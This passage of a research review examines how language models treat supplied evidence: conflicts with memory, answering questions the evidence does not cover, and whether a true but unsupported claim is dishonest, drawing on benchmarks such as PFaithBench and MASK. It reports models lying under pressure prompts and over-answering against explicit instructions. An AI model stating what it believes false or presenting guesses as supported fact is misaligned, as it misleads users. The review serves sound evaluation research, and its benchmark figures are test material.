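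Fluency may not explain the whole increase. For Pythia-2.8B, a small model, inserting 128 tokens of text about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93%. In other model families, the same text often lowered the share, by as much as 39 points.

The experiments also differ in what the models remember. Longpre and colleagues' models had trained on many of the test questions, while Kortukov and colleagues selected questions that the models got wrong, so the "memory" may have been little more than a guess. A model can also have a low rate of answering from memory because it has nothing to recall. When Fouilhé and colleagues asked about book authors without any conflicting statement, the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters got none right. Their near-zero use of memory under conflict is therefore not evidence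 that they read the context faithfully.

Keeping the memory answer also means different things in these studies. A model that always chose the correct source would fail nearly all the conflicts in Longpre and colleagues' study and pass all those in Kortukov and colleagues'. The second study shows that models usually give up a wrong answer when a document corrects it, but not whether they would give up a right one as easily.

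Even small changes in wording can affect how often a model uses its memory. Fouilhé and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B's use of memory differed by 95 points between a question-and-answer format and a sentence to complete that began "Of course, the capital of", though their abstract gives the largest change as 80 points. A rate measured with one template may therefore be a poor guide to what a model would do with another.

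### When the task decides which source is right

Most of these studies assume that the model should follow the passage. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, kept the conflicting facts the same and changed what the model had to do with them:

- copy the sentence that answers the question, which they treat as needing no knowledge;
- answer from the passage alone;
- answer from memory alone, with the passage as a distraction;
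- give both the passage's answer and the memory answer;
- answer from two passages that disagree, without being told which to trust, and explain the conflict.

The same answer from memory is wrong in the second task and the only right one in the third. Some passages agreed with the model's memory, some contradicted it plausibly, and others absurdly. In one absurd passage, a witch's dance party had caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars.

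Conflict between the passage and the model's memory made little difference to copying, but it hurt all six models when the task needed knowledge. When GPT-5.2, which a later version of the paper includes, had to answer from the passage alone, it was about 31 points less accurate with absurd passages than with agreeing ones. When it had to answer from memory alone, its accuracy was 89.2% with agreeing passages, 71.8% with absurd ones and 33.7% with plausible contradictions. So it sometimes relied on memory when told to use the passage, and vice versa.

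Sun and colleagues also tested GPT-4o as a judge on 50 answers written from such passages. Its average kappa with the human annotators was 0.79, and the humans' kappa with each other was 0.90. In one case, the question was whether one can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was "Yes". The passage recommended sandpaper and motor oil, and the model's answer repeated that advice. GPT-4o marked the answer as incorrect because the remedies were dangerous, so it failed false claims that the source supported. Sun and colleagues suspect that stronger models may make this problem worse, but they report no test of a stronger judge. Qi and colleagues found the opposite error, in which judges passed true claims that the source lacked.

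Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tries to explain the varied results by separating three situations. If the model sees only a passage, the passage's quality should matter most. If the model has already committed to an answer, the strength of its knowledge of the fact should matter most. If the instructions name a source, the instructions should determine the answer. The experiments tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on 450 PopQA questions, each paired with one sentence that stated a rival answer.

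The claim about instructions has the clearest support. On 100 of the questions, the models were told either to use only the document or to use their own knowledge. Among answers that matched one of the two sources, all five models followed the document 100% of the time when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge, they followed it less often, from 6.1% of the time for GPT-5.5 to 70.8% for DeepSeek V3.

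However, these percentages leave out many answers that matched neither the document nor the model's trained answer. The paper reports that under the second instruction Claude followed the document 7.6% of the time and gave its trained answer the other 92.4%. But the rates for obscure, middling and famous facts imply that Claude followed the document on 5 of the 100 questions, and 5 is 7.6% of 66. So Claude gave its trained answer on about 61 questions, and about 34 answers matched neither source. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, about 49 answers matched neither. Some of these may have been refusals or new errors, and the text-matching program may have missed some short names.

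The evidence for the second claim is also fairly good. After stating its own answer in an earlier turn, Claude switched to the document's answer for 95.3% of the most obscure facts but only 71.7% of the best known. GPT-5.5's figures were 94.6% and 71.0%, though the paper's discussion mistakenly gives the 94.6% as the figure for well-known facts. Whether stating an answer first caused the resistance is less clear, because that prompt also added the words "New source disagrees".

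The experiments don't test the first claim, as Jeripity Venkata acknowledges, because every passage was the same kind of plain assertion. Support for that claim comes from earlier papers, which the study describes unreliably. The study reports that Longpre and colleagues' models ignored the document 47% of the time, but their main results range up to 20% for one training set and up to 75% for the other. One of the four contradictions it tries to resolve is between Xie and colleagues and a paper cited under other names, but the reference for that paper leads to Xie and colleagues' own work.

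### What carries over to absent claims

In a conflict, the passage offers a rival answer, and the model only has to use it. When the passage doesn't cover the question, the model has to notice the gap and decide what to do about it. Consider two models:

- The first uses the passage's answer if there is one, and otherwise answers from memory.
- The second uses the passage's answer if there is one, and otherwise states that the passage doesn't give it.

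Both models follow the misprinted passage and answer that Curie received the physics prize in 1905, so both get a perfect score in a conflict test, and more conflict tests wouldn't distinguish them. They differ when asked what year she received the chemistry prize. The first answers 1911, and the second says the passage doesn't mention it.

Xie and colleagues tested ChatGPT and Llama2-7B with passages that conflicted with the models' memory, and also with only irrelevant passages. In the second test, the models had firm answers from memory to the PopQA questions, but the right response was "Uncertain".

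| Model | Memorization ratio, two opposing passages | Memory answer, one irrelevant passage | Irrelevant answer | "Uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7% | 9.8% | 18.2% | 72.0% |
| Llama2-7B | 2.6% | 6.3% | 92.4% | 1.4% |

ChatGPT and Llama2-7B look nearly the same under conflict, but they differed when they had no relevant evidence. Given three irrelevant passages, ChatGPT declined to answer by choosing "Uncertain" 83.5% of the time, compared with 0.7% for Llama2-7B.

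Most of Llama2-7B's answers in this test didn't come from its memory, though. Xie and colleagues think that the irrelevant passages distracted it. So the result shows that a model can follow context that conflicts with its memory and still answer nearly every question the context leaves open, but not that it answers with true facts it remembers. Both models are from 2023, and they chose from fixed options instead of writing their own answers.

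Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Unseen*, also tested both situations on the same two models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They kept only questions that a model answered consistently without documents, then placed a passage with either the same answer or a different one inside increasing amounts of irrelevant text. As the text grew longer, the models gave their answer from memory more often, even when the passage contradicted it. The effect was stronger in Llama-3.1-8B. In a separate test with only irrelevant text, longer inputs also led to more answers from memory.

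Fu and colleagues count those answers as successes in the second test because the model had the correct answer in memory. A strict scorer would count them all as errors. The conflicts between the passages and the model's memory are also weaker than they look, because the questions come from *Who's Who* (2024), a dataset of Wikipedia passages about different people or things that share a name. A passage about one doesn't contradict a true statement about another, so the answer from memory may be right about the namesake the model learned about.

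They also tried a method called STRING, which changes how a model represents the positions of distant words so that it can use long inputs better. It improved answers when the passage contained the right one. But when the text was irrelevant, the models gave fewer correct answers from memory and more wrong answers taken from the text. Making a model rely more on its context didn't help it recognize that the context had no answer.

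*Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) summarizes an earlier experiment with a similar result. Researchers changed some passages so that they no longer supported an answer, but the models largely ignored the changes and gave a plausible name from the passages.

Experiments on conflict still support some inferences about absent evidence. If a model repeats its remembered answer when the passage gives a different one, its memory can affect an answer despite the evidence, and there is no reason to assume this won't happen when the passage doesn't address the question. Instructions have a large effect in these experiments, so they are also an obvious thing to vary in tests of absent claims. But neither result shows how often a model will add claims that are absent from the evidence. A model might reject a passage because it recognizes a false statement, yet decline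 to answer when the passage has nothing on the subject.

A model with a high rate of following context may still add a lot of its own. Conflict tests require one fact and usually check only whether the answer contains one of two strings. Fouilhé and colleagues' main classifier checks at most ten new tokens, while a model writing a summary can add something in any of many sentences. If a model answers "1905" and then mentions Curie's 1911 chemistry prize, a test that checks for the passage's date will record that it followed the context, but a strict scorer will count the addition as an error.

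## What do models do when the evidence does not cover the question?

Tests of when a model answers and when it declines measure two faults. *Over-answering* is giving an answer when the supplied evidence is insufficient and the task calls for saying so. *Over-abstention* is declining to answer when the evidence is sufficient. A test has to measure both, because a model that declines every question never over-answers.

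### One question, two contexts

*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces PFaithBench, a benchmark in which each question appears twice, first with a context that contains the answer and then with nearly the same text without the key information. One question is when Massachusetts first required children to be educated in schools. The first context mentions the beginnings of compulsory education "in Massachusetts in 1852". The second omits those words but keeps everything else, including a list of Supreme Court cases on private schooling.

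The benchmark has 3,344 such pairs in four sets. For 1,000 questions that need facts from several passages, the researchers replaced one of those passages with an irrelevant one. Another 762 questions need only one passage, which a language model rewrote to remove the answer. The last two sets share 791 questions and both give sufficient context, but in one set the context is true and in the other it states a false answer that the model is supposed to repeat. Two postgraduate students checked the rewritten contexts and threw out more than a fifth of them because they could still support the answer.

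The prompt tells every model to answer only from the context, not to guess, and to reply "I don't know" if the context is insufficient. Over-answering therefore breaks an explicit rule. A judge compares each reply with a reference answer and labels it correct, wrong or an abstention. If *y⁺* is the reply to the sufficient context and *y⁻* the reply to the insufficient one, the main measures are:

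```
over-answering  = P(y⁻ is correct or wrong)
over-abstention = P(y⁺ is an abstention)
leakage         = P(y⁻ is correct)
```

The table shows averages over the four sets for seven of the 39 entries. Twelve models appear twice in the full list, with and without a "thinking" mode in which they reason at length before answering.

| Model | Over-answering | Over-abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, thinking | 56.6% | 2.1% |
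| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.7% | 8.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.6% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, no thinking | 27.9% | 6.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking | 17.3% | 8.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 12.2% | 48.4% |

By these averages, 34 of the 39 entries over-answer more often than they over-abstain, although the paper's text gives the count as 35. Olmo-3-7B has the lowest over-answering rate, but it declines to answer almost half the questions it could have answered from the context.

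Thinking raised over-answering in ten of the twelve models tested with and without it. But it lowered Qwen3.5-9B's rate from 32.1% to 17.3%. With thinking, that model also had the best combined result in the benchmark, answering correctly with the sufficient context and abstaining with the insufficient one for 64.4% of pairs. All the models have open weights and at most 70 billion parameters, and the newest date from April 2026, so the rates may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

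### Correct answers that count as failures

Zhang and colleagues' third measure, *internal knowledge leakage*, is the rate at which a model gives the reference answer even though the context doesn't support it. The benchmark counts every such answer as a failure, which applies the strict-support rule to whole answers. A scorer using the factual-correctness rule would subtract the leakage from the over-answering rate.

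| Model family | Over-answering | Leakage | Share of over-answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 36.4% | 14.7% | 40% |
| Phi | 29.0% | 11.8% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6 | 42.2% | 12.7% | 30% |
| Gemma | 36.5% | 8.8% | 24% |
| Qwen3.5, thinking | 46.6% | 6.9% | 15% |
| Olmo | 14.6% | 5.8% | 40% |

The error rate on insufficient contexts would fall from 36.4% to 21.7% for the Llama models, but only from 46.6% to 39.7% for the Qwen3.5 models with thinking.

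These figures understate how many over-answers were true, because one of the four sets has deliberately false reference answers. One question in that set is about the singer Camila Cabello's native language, and a sentence in the sufficient context gives it as Catalan. Without that sentence, Llama-3.3-70B answered "Spanish". That is true, but it counts as wrong rather than as leakage because it doesn't match the reference. The paper still presents this reply as a typical case of leakage. If we leave out this set and assume it contributed no leakage, the share of over-answers that were correct ranges from 19% for Qwen3.5 with thinking to 54% for Olmo.

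Zhang and colleagues conclude that over-answering is closely associated with leakage. All the models show some leakage, and within most families it rises with model size. But in most families, the majority of over-answers are wrong even when the false-reference set is excluded. When the Qwen3.5 models were switched to thinking mode, over-answering rose by 11 points while leakage fell by 2, so the extra answers were not facts the models had correctly recalled.

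### Training on answers and on abstentions

One possible cause is how developers train models to reason. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when training rewards only correct answers, a justified "I don't know" counts as a mistake, so the model learns to always try to answer. They didn't inspect how the 39 entries were trained, but they trained smaller models themselves on different mixes of examples.

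When the context was insufficient, a model earned +1 for abstaining and −1 for answering. When it was sufficient, the model earned +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for abstaining. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the four sets.

| Training examples with sufficient context | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.1% | 74.4% | 0.0% |
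| 25% | 16.3% | 15.7% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 13.1% | 14.5% | 3.4% |
| 75% | 37.4% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| 100% | 99.6% | 0.0% | 24.3% |

Before this training, the model over-answered 48.7% of the time and over-abstained 8.7% of the time. Training on an even mix cut over-answering by almost three quarters and raised over-abstention by about six percentage points. Training on answers alone almost eliminated abstention.

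The source of the training examples also matters. In another experiment, all the answerable training questions needed several passages and all the unanswerable ones needed only one. Llama-3.1-8B then over-answered 63.4% of the multi-passage test questions and over-abstained on 61.7% of the single-passage ones. When the two sources were swapped, it over-abstained on 95.6% of the multi-passage questions and over-answered 83.2% of the single-passage ones. The model had apparently learned to recognize the dataset instead of checking whether the context contained the answer. Training on an answerable and an unanswerable version of the same question reduced over-answering to 18.1% on multi-passage questions and 13.7% on single-passage ones. A low over-answering rate on one dataset can therefore come from a shortcut that fails on another.

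### Does a correct answer show that the model remembered it?

The word "leakage" implies that the answer came from memory, but a model could also have guessed it or worked it out from what remained in the context.

The version of Llama-3.1-8B trained only on answers tried to answer nearly every question. On the 791 shared questions, it matched the reference answer 30.0% of the time when that answer was true, but only 1.8% of the time when it was false. A model guessing blindly would match a plausible false answer about as often as the true one, so knowledge of the world must explain most of the gap.

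However, outside knowledge can help a model answer a question even when it doesn't include the answer. The shortened passage about Cabello still gives her birthplace as Havana, and in its written reasoning the model infers from Cuba's official language that her native language is Spanish. It may never have learned her native language as a separate fact. The inference resembles the one about the green jacket and the Masters Tournament, which Ding and colleagues classed as dependent on both the document and outside knowledge.

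Leftover clues probably matter more for questions that need several passages, because the researchers removed only one passage. The same always-answering model was correct on 52.8% of those questions, compared with 12.7% of the single-passage ones. Some of the multi-passage questions also ask the model to compare two things, so a guess has a good chance of being right.

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had already found many correct answers of this kind from models that are now old. They call a context sufficient if it allows some plausible answer to the question, and insufficient if its information is incomplete or inconclusive. The answer may be false, so a passage with a misprinted date still counts as sufficient. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label three datasets by this definition. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 examples.

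The table shows how often each model was correct when the context was insufficient.

| Model | FreshQA | Musique | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.1% | 61.4% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41.2% | 49.5% | 49.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.3% | 40.4% | 38.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 6.9% | 10.1% | 37.9% |

Joren and colleagues read through such cases and sorted them into eight types. In one type, the model already knew the answer from training. In others, the question had only two possible answers, such as whether a total eclipse would occur in the United States that year, or which of two bands had more members. Sometimes the context gave one of the facts needed to reach the answer and the model supplied another. One passage, for example, listed the actresses in the film *Claudine's Return* but not the television role the question asked about. The remaining types include lucky readings of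 an ambiguous question and mistakes by the automatic raters.

They don't count how often each type occurred. They believe prior knowledge explains most of the correct answers, but they report that many remained after they removed the questions a model could answer without documents. Evidently, a context can help a model reach an answer that the context doesn't support.

The rates were much lower on the 115 examples with human labels. The context was insufficient for 52 of them, and five models answered between 4 and 12 of those correctly (7.7% to 23.1%). The researchers had chosen these questions to be hard and to depend on the context, so models were likely to guess or remember fewer answers. Mistaken labels may also have inflated the higher rates. In either case, the share of unsupported answers that are correct depends heavily on the choice of questions.

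*MemoReason* (2026) tests more directly whether memory causes over-answering, by comparing models on the same task with real and fictitious versions of the material. If it does, models should over-answer more on the real version, because they can't remember invented facts. They did so slightly, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

A leakage rate measures correct answers that the evidence doesn't support, whatever their origin. Some may come from memory, which is the obvious explanation for famous facts. But to attribute an answer to memory, a researcher would at least have to ask the same question with no context.

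### Questions that the evidence covers in part

People often ask several things at once, and the available material may cover only some of them. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, tested such cases in a small pilot. In one scenario, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English test score is needed, and whether an average of 70% is enough. The model receives reference material on one, two or all three parts of the question. The pilot has five such scenarios with six sets of material each, making 30 cases with 50 covered and 40 uncovered parts.

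Mohammadi also deliberately included material that could lead a reader to an unsupported conclusion. One set says that visa applicants must pay a health surcharge and that their families have the same entitlement to healthcare as they do. It doesn't say what the payment buys, but a reader could easily conclude that paying it makes healthcare free for everyone.

A judge gives each part of the question its own verdict. If the material doesn't cover a part, the model may say that it doesn't know, refer the user elsewhere or leave the part out, but it may not make a claim. "I don't know, but it usually depends on X" counts as a claim. For a covered part, the judge has a separate verdict for an answer that uses the material correctly but adds something the material doesn't support, even if the addition is true.

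The basic prompt describes the model as an advisory assistant and the text as "your reference material", without specifying whether the model may use anything else. In the second condition, Mohammadi added one sentence instructing the model to answer only from the material and to say so if the material doesn't cover part of the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B each answered every case five times under both prompts.

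| Model and prompt | Uncovered parts with a claim | Covered parts with an added claim | Covered parts left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, default | 71% | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, instructed | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, default | 90% | 26% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructed | 6% | 8% | 7% |

The extra sentence almost eliminated gap-filling in both models. Llama also began to withhold some answers that the material contained, but Haiku showed no such effect on this measure. The 71% figure is imprecise (95% interval 55% to 86%), and Haiku's rate varied from 40% in a scenario about family rights to 97% in one about automated job applications.

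Mohammadi wrote the reference material himself and did not check any claim against the actual visa or admissions rules. So the 71% can't be split into true and false additions, and the rate under the factual-correctness rule is unknown.

### When "most" becomes "all"

The instructed models rarely added new facts. Their remaining errors mostly overstated the material. For example, "Most programmes require 6.5" became a claim that the required score is 6.5. In another case, the material said that many job sites prohibit bots, and a model asked about using one answered with an unqualified "No".

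A model can make such errors without drawing on memory, just by leaving out a qualifier. These errors also fit awkwardly into the three classes of claim. If most programmes require 6.5, all of them may, so the stronger claim is absent from the evidence but not contradicted by it. However, people usually say "most" when they know of exceptions, and a single exception makes the stronger claim false. A strengthened claim is therefore more likely to fail under the factual-correctness rule than an ordinary true addition. Sometimes the strengthened claim contradicts the evidence. For example, one source required a lawful basis "such as consent or a contract", but the model told the user that explicit consent was necessary.

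A student who reads that the required score is 6.5 may pass over a programme that would accept a lower score. Users also have most reason to trust the answer in the parts the source covers, because the rest of the sentence does come from the source.

### A different judge, a different result

These small changes are hard to judge. Mohammadi labelled three samples of 30 parts each without seeing the judge's verdicts. In the first round, before the verdict for added claims existed, he and the judge agreed on 28 parts, with a kappa of 0.89. After he introduced the new verdict, they agreed on 18, and kappa fell to 0.45. With clearer rules in the third round, it rose to 0.52. Both could easily judge whether the model had answered a part but had trouble judging whether it had slightly overstated the material.

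Haiku itself judged the answers in these results. Mohammadi then had Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model from the same family, judge them too.

| Answers by | Uncovered parts with a claim: Haiku as judge, Sonnet as judge | Covered parts with an added claim: Haiku as judge, Sonnet as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, default | 71%, 85% | 25%, 56% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, instructed | 0%, 2% | 2%, 17% |
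| Llama 3.1 8B, default | 90%, 93% | 26%, 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructed | 6%, 9% | 8%, 19% |

The effect of the instruction on uncovered parts holds with either judge, but the difference between the two models appears only when Haiku is the judge. Under the default prompt with Haiku as the judge, Haiku handled 54% of all parts correctly and Llama 44%, and the 95% interval for the difference is 1 to 19 points. With Sonnet as the judge, the figures are 30% and 32%, with no clear difference between the models.

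Haiku may have favoured its own answers. But Sonnet found many more added claims in both models' answers, so Mohammadi thinks Haiku's general leniency explains most of the gap. The data can't separate the two explanations.

He also tried Ragas, a metric from Es and colleagues that measures the share of an answer's statements that the context supports. He ran it on 20 of the hand-labelled answers, and all of them scored below 1, including five that he considered clean. Ragas counted sentences such as "I don't have that information" as unsupported because no passage in the material states them. It also counted advice and arithmetic on the supplied figures as unsupported. A model that correctly declines to fill a gap therefore loses points for saying so, and a good answer contains more such sentences when the material has more gaps.

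The pilot's main weakness is that it used so few people and models. One author wrote the cases, the reference material and the rubric, and was also the only human labeller. He tested two models, and both judges come from the same family as one of them. Haiku's instructed answers are nearly perfect on uncovered parts, so these cases couldn't distinguish it from a better model.

### What one instruction changes, and what it leaves

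*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) reports a similar effect in a larger experiment, which replaced the facts in the prompt with a notice that none were available. Six models scored 0.299 on F1 when the prompt allowed other knowledge and 0.035 when it limited them to the supplied facts. F1 here measures how well their answers matched the correct ones. The models could answer some of the questions from memory, but they mostly stopped doing so when told to. According to the study, this can invalidate an evaluation that uses different prompts for the conditions it compares, because the wording may cause a change that seems to come from the evidence.

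In PFaithBench, however, models often answer questions that the evidence does not cover, despite an explicit rule against it. Three of the studies test Llama 3.1 8B, and each instructs it to abstain when the evidence is insufficient.

| Study | Evidence that the model sees | Unanswerable questions or parts that it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Setiawan | five related passages, none with the answer | 0% and 0.9%, on two datasets |
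| Mohammadi | material on some parts of the question | 6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | the original context without a key fact | 48.7% |

The first row comes from *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026), which tested three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. The range is wide most likely because missing evidence is easier to notice in some studies than in others. Five passages that only share a topic with the question give a model little information it can use, while a passage that lacks only one fact can still seem to answer the question and may contain clues to the answer. But the studies also differ in their questions, prompts and judges. Setiawan made the models fill in a field marked "answer" or "abstain", which reminds them every time that they can abstain. Without any passages, his models also answered only 12% of the questions used for this comparison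 correctly.

The instruction was far less effective when one passage contained a planted false answer. The three models still answered between 13.6% and 74.3% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. Checking whether evidence is sufficient can't be expected to reveal that it is false. Setiawan counts all these answers as failures, although strict-support scoring would count any that repeat the passage as supported.

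Adding the rule about abstaining to a prompt that already limited the models to the context also reduced the share of answerable questions they answered, from 91.7% to 79.3%. A little under half of the answers they stopped giving had been correct.

A rate measured without an instruction depends on how the model interprets an ambiguous prompt. "Here is your reference material" could mean that the material is the only permitted source or that it is there to help. A human adviser with a leaflet on the desk would normally answer the third question from experience, and many clients would want that. Haiku's drop from 71% to 0% shows that it could identify the gaps in these cases and leave them open, but it had treated the vague prompt as permission to fill them. Calling the default rate a failure rate therefore assumes that the strict reading was the right one.

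The prompt that Joren and colleagues used falls in between. It told models to use only the search results, but it also required every reply to end with "The answer is:" and didn't say what to do if the results contained no answer. A model that answered from memory broke the first instruction, but a model that declined had to work out for itself how to handle the required ending. PFaithBench tells models both to use only the evidence and what to do when the answer is missing, so its over-answering rates are better evidence that models fail to notice gaps or to follow instructions.

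## Is a true but unsupported claim an overclaim, and is it dishonest?

When a model fills a gap in its evidence and happens to be right, people who still object may have any of three complaints in mind:

- The claim is false.
- The speaker does not believe it.
- The speaker presents support that it lacks.

We can usually check whether a claim is true in an encyclopedia, and we can check whether the model believes it by asking the model neutral questions. To judge whether the claim is an overclaim, we need to know what evidence the model had and what its wording led the reader to expect.

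Suppose a model answers 1911 whenever it is asked for the date of Marie Curie's chemistry prize. If it adds that date to a note on her physics prize, only the third complaint could apply. If a model firmly believes that Curie won the Peace Prize in 1921 and adds that instead, the first complaint applies and perhaps the third, but not the second. A model with no settled answer that happens to guess 1911 has written something true that it neither believes nor disbelieves. Its main fault is presenting a guess as a fact.

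### Honesty as a match with belief

On one view, a speaker is honest if its statements match its beliefs. Ren and colleagues built the MASK benchmark on this view. They define lying as making a statement *S* that differs from the speaker's belief *B*, with the intent that the receiver accept *S* as true. MASK makes two comparisons, where *T* is the truth:

```
honesty:   does S match B?
accuracy:  does B match T?
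```

Neither one compares the statement with a document. An absent claim that the model believes is therefore honest, even if it is wrong.

Ren and colleagues argue for separating honesty from accuracy because many supposed tests of honesty measure knowledge instead. A model that has learned more facts makes fewer false statements, so it looks more honest on such a test even if it is just as likely to say what it believes to be false. The distinction also fits how we blame people, since we don't call a pupil a liar for repeating a textbook's mistake.

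Each MASK example has a proposition with a blank, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was {value}". A *pressure prompt* gives the model a reason to fill the blank falsely, for instance in a press statement. The model also answers neutral questions that measure its belief. A judge translates each answer into a value for the blank, and a program compares the values. A vague answer such as "some people say" has no value, so it counts as evasion, not a lie. On 150 examples the researchers labelled by hand, the automatic result matched their labels 86.4% of the time.

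The 2025 study tested 30 models. Among the ten in its published list, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. The honesty score is one minus this share, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 73.4%. But no model in the main comparison openly stated its belief in more than 46% of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore evaded the question or had no consistent belief in at least 27% of cases, and the score treats these the same as honest answers.

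This way of scoring can rate a model as more honest simply because it has fewer beliefs. Suppose two models each contradict half of their beliefs, but one has a belief about all 100 propositions and the other about only 60. The first lies 50 times and scores 50%, while the second lies 30 times and scores 70%. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that training compute correlated strongly with accuracy (87.3%, where 100% means the same ranking) and negatively with honesty (−59.9%). They also found that larger models held consistent beliefs more often. Part of the negative correlation may therefore exist because small models have fewer beliefs to contradict.

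There is some evidence that the labels capture more than a difference in wording. After GPT-4o answered, the researchers asked it a follow-up question that removed the pressure to lie, for instance by taking the model out of its assigned role. Its admissions and denials of lying matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases.

Later models score much higher. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarizes Anthropic's system card (a developer's report on how it tested a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. It gives MASK honesty rates of 95.4% for Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If Anthropic used the same formula, these rates should be compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 73.4%. Later models may also have seen some of the examples in training, since 1,000 of the 1,500 are public. Ren and colleagues kept the other 500 private to check for this.

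We would learn little about additions to a document from even a perfect MASK score, because the benchmark gives models a motive to lie, and a model that adds Curie's second prize to a note usually has none. One of the six categories of MASK examples does rely on supplied evidence. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes its prompts as privately giving the model some facts and encouraging it to tell the user a false story. This category has no belief questions because the facts are already in the prompt, so MASK scores these statements against the supplied facts instead of the model's beliefs. An addition that doesn't contradict those facts would presumably still pass.

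### Honesty as having grounds

On the other view, to assert something is to vouch for it, so a speaker needs grounds as well as sincerity. The philosopher Paul Grice included this in his *maxim of quality*, one of the rules that he thought people follow in conversation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* quotes its general rule, which is to try to make a true contribution, and two more specific ones:

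- "Do not say that which you believe to be false."
- "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence."

The three rules correspond to the three complaints. MASK tests the first specific rule, and the lucky guess about 1911 breaks only the second.

Grice didn't specify how much evidence is adequate. Timothy Williamson proposed a demanding standard, the *knowledge norm*, under which one may assert something only if one knows it. He thinks this rule partly defines assertion, much as the rules of chess define chess.

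One argument for it starts from sentences that G. E. Moore found absurd, such as "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do." Both halves could be true, so the sentence doesn't contradict itself. On this account, it sounds wrong because anyone who asserts that dogs bark presents herself as knowing it. People also respond to plain statements with "How do you know?", and the speaker can't answer that she never claimed to know. If she answers "I think so", she has replaced her claim with a weaker one.

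The lottery argument is closer to what language models do. Before the draw is announced, it is odd to tell a ticket holder flatly that his ticket will lose, even if the odds against it are a million to one. Williamson says this is because nobody yet knows that it will lose. Many claims that models add seem to rest on similar odds. One of the true-seeming additions in RAGTruth was that a restaurant takes credit cards. Most restaurants do, so the claim is probably true, but the knowledge norm forbids stating it flatly about a restaurant whose record doesn't mention it.

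Critics think the knowledge norm is too strict. Matthew Weiner argues that people properly make predictions they don't know to be true, and that an assertion only has to be true. Igor Douven and Jennifer Lackey require that the claim be credible or reasonable to believe. Lackey even allows a speaker to assert something she can't bring herself to believe, as long as she has and appreciates strong evidence for it. In *Assertion, Knowledge, and Lotteries*, Kvanvig defends justified belief as the standard instead of knowledge.

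The table applies some of these standards to three absent claims about Curie, stated plainly.

| Standard | 1911, consistently recalled | 1911, a lucky guess | 1921 Peace Prize, firmly believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth (Weiner) | proper | proper | improper |
| Match with belief (MASK) | honest | not a lie | honest |
| Knowledge (Williamson) | proper, if memory gives knowledge | improper | improper |
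| Reasonable to believe (Douven, Lackey) | proper, if memory is a good ground | improper | depends on how good the model's memory is |
| *Strict-support rule, for comparison* | error | error | error |

Only the strict-support rule rejects all three. The philosophers ask whether the speaker has adequate grounds of any kind, but the strict rule requires those grounds to be in one particular text. A scorer who calls every claim absent from that text an overclaim therefore needs to explain why it was the only permitted source.

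Williamson's defenders deny that his norm is too strict. They say that a speaker with good grounds who turns out to be wrong has broken the norm but has an excuse. Critics object that this adds to the senses in which an assertion can be proper. The distinction is still useful for scoring, because it lets a scorer record an error without accusing the model of dishonesty.

A scorer also doesn't have to settle which norm is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion* cites Keith DeRose's complaint that Williamson's only reason for thinking there is a single norm is that it would make a simpler theory. Scorers can apply different standards to different uses, as long as they state which one they used.

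### Does memory count as grounds?

Memory is an ordinary source of justification for people. Someone who says that Curie won the chemistry prize can answer "How do you know?" with "I learned it at school", and few listeners would ask for further evidence.

Mikkel Gerken's account requires a speaker to be able to give reasons for what she asserts, but a model usually can't trace a fact to a particular text in its training data. Another test is how often the model is right when it answers from memory. Gemini 3 Pro was right far more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash on the FACTS Parametric questions, so the same sentence might have adequate grounds when it comes from the first model but not from the second. An average over many questions is still only a rough guide to any one claim, since models recall famous facts better than obscure ones.

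Consistent answers are no substitute for this kind of record, because a model can give the same outdated answer every time.

Some claims can't rest on training. A model has to read a private report to know what is in it, and run a new program to observe what it does. Training might help it guess, but a plain statement about either implies that the model knows.

### Four ways to mention the chemistry prize

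Sanford Goldberg argues that the standard for assertion varies with context. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks the standard depends on what all parties could reasonably take to be common ground about their interests and their need for information. This view is useful for judging claims made from supplied evidence, because an instruction to use only one source can become part of that common ground. The four cases below use the sentence about Curie's physics prize as the source.

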